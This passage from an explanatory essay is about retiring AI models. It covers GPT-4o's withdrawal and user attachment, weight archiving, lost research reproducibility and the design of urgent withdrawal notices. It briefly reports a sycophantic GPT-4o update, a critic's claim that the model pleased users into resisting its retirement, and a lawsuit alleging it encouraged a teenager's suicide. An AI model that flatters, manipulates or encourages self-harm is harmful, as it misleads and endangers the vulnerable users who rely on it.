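The same model may have comforted some users and harmed others. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic update of April 2025 within days, so that episode is weak evidence about the version people later campaigned to keep. According to Wu, OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance than with GPT-4o among GPT-5's improvements. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself sued OpenAI, alleging that GPT-4o had encouraged him. None of this shows how often GPT-4o caused harm.

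VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* includes one critic's view that the protest was itself evidence of the danger, because GPT-4o was so good at pleasing people that it led them to resist its retirement. But people also protest when they lose something useful, so we can't tell from the protest whether a model was manipulative or good. To tell, we would need evidence about what happened to users, such as whether heavy use made them more isolated or delayed their getting help.

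A user's sincere gratitude does not show that the model was safe for everyone. OpenAI presented its decision as an ordinary retirement. It did not mention safety in its January announcement, and it left dated versions of GPT-4o available to developers for another 11 months. If it had withdrawn the model because of harm, it would have owed users an explanation of what was wrong, and those who were attached to the model might have needed more support.

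### Keeping the weights of retired models

In November 2025 Anthropic committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. It accepts that retiring a model forces users to switch models, ends comparative research and creates risks to safety and to "model welfare", meaning any interests the models might have. According to Hong's *Anthropic Has Been Interviewing Its Models Before Retiring Them*, the company also interviews models before retiring them. As of December 2026, Anthropic still hoped to make past models publicly available again "at some point". OpenAI's and Google's retirement policies contain no similar promise about weights.

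After an accident, investigators could use an archive to ask the model the same questions again and see how often it repeats a dangerous answer. They could then try earlier versions to find out when the fault appeared. An archive of weights alone may not be enough. It would not have reproduced the faults in Claude Code in the spring of 2026, which came from the surrounding software. A useful archive also needs the system prompt, filters, settings and a record of when each was in use.

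Archiving a withdrawn model leaves some risks in place. Someone could steal the weights, and an old model may have weaker protections than its successors. If a company withdrew a model because it could reveal patients' records, the archived copy could still reveal them. The company can reduce these risks by keeping the files offline and letting only approved researchers query the model, but it can't promise to preserve a model that a court may order it to destroy.

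### Studies that nobody can repeat

The best measurement of lost reproducibility comes from the study of fifteen hosted models mentioned earlier. Ten of them disappeared from the provider's service within about three months. Wu's study will soon have the same problem, because GPT-4o mini shuts down in January 2027. Other researchers will still be able to check the model's classifications by hand, but they won't be able to run the same procedure through OpenAI's standard service.

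The loss is greater for GPT-4o itself. OpenAI kept updating the version in ChatGPT, but Wu notes that the company never released a dated snapshot of its later form. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so a psychologist who wanted to test the model that people mourned in 2026 would have to use a version without OpenAI's 2025 changes.

Rerouting causes a less visible problem, because a researcher whose program still requests Gemini 3.7 Flash will get answers from Gemini 3.8 Flash and may publish them under the wrong model's name. Providers also remove settings that researchers use. Researchers often set a model's *temperature*, which controls how much its answers vary, to zero so that results are easier to repeat, but Anthropic's newest API version rejects that setting for every model.

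Researchers can save every answer with the date and exact model version, and repeat the main tests on an open-weight model. After a withdrawal, others can use the saved answers to check the analysis, but they can't ask the model anything new.

### What an urgent notice should tell users

A routine retirement notice covers little more than the model, its shutdown date and the recommended replacement. That is enough when nothing is wrong with the model. If the provider withdraws it over a fault, users also need to know whether they can trust the work they have already done with it. The table gives the invented example of a model that hospitals use to summarise letters.

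| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Affected versions and dates | The version of 3 March, in the app and the API, from 3 to 9 March; no earlier version |
| The fault | In tests, one summary in 400 left out the word "not" |
| Past outputs | Compare every summary from those days with the original letter, starting with patients who are about to have treatment |
| Replacement | The version of 10 January takes over at 6 p.m.; every answer will name the version that produced it |
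| Terms of return | A corrected version must pass a published test, which an outside hospital will repeat; next announcement on 16 March |

The instructions on past outputs are the easiest to forget, and users can follow them only if they know which outputs are affected. A hospital that used a moving alias, a model name that the provider switches to new versions over time, may not know which version it was using on 5 March. The provider should be able to check its own records and tell the hospital.

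When a security fault leads to a withdrawal, the provider may have to withhold details that would help an attacker. It can still describe the kind of harm and the conditions for restoring the model. Italy's regulator published such conditions for ChatGPT in 2023, but the US order against Fable 5 included none.

The notice also has to reach people who are not the provider's direct customers. Anthropic emails those who use a model through its own API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Resellers and app makers would have to pass on an urgent warning. OpenAI already lets programs look up a model's shutdown date. If there were a similar field for urgent withdrawals, a program running overnight could check it and stop, even when nobody is reading email.
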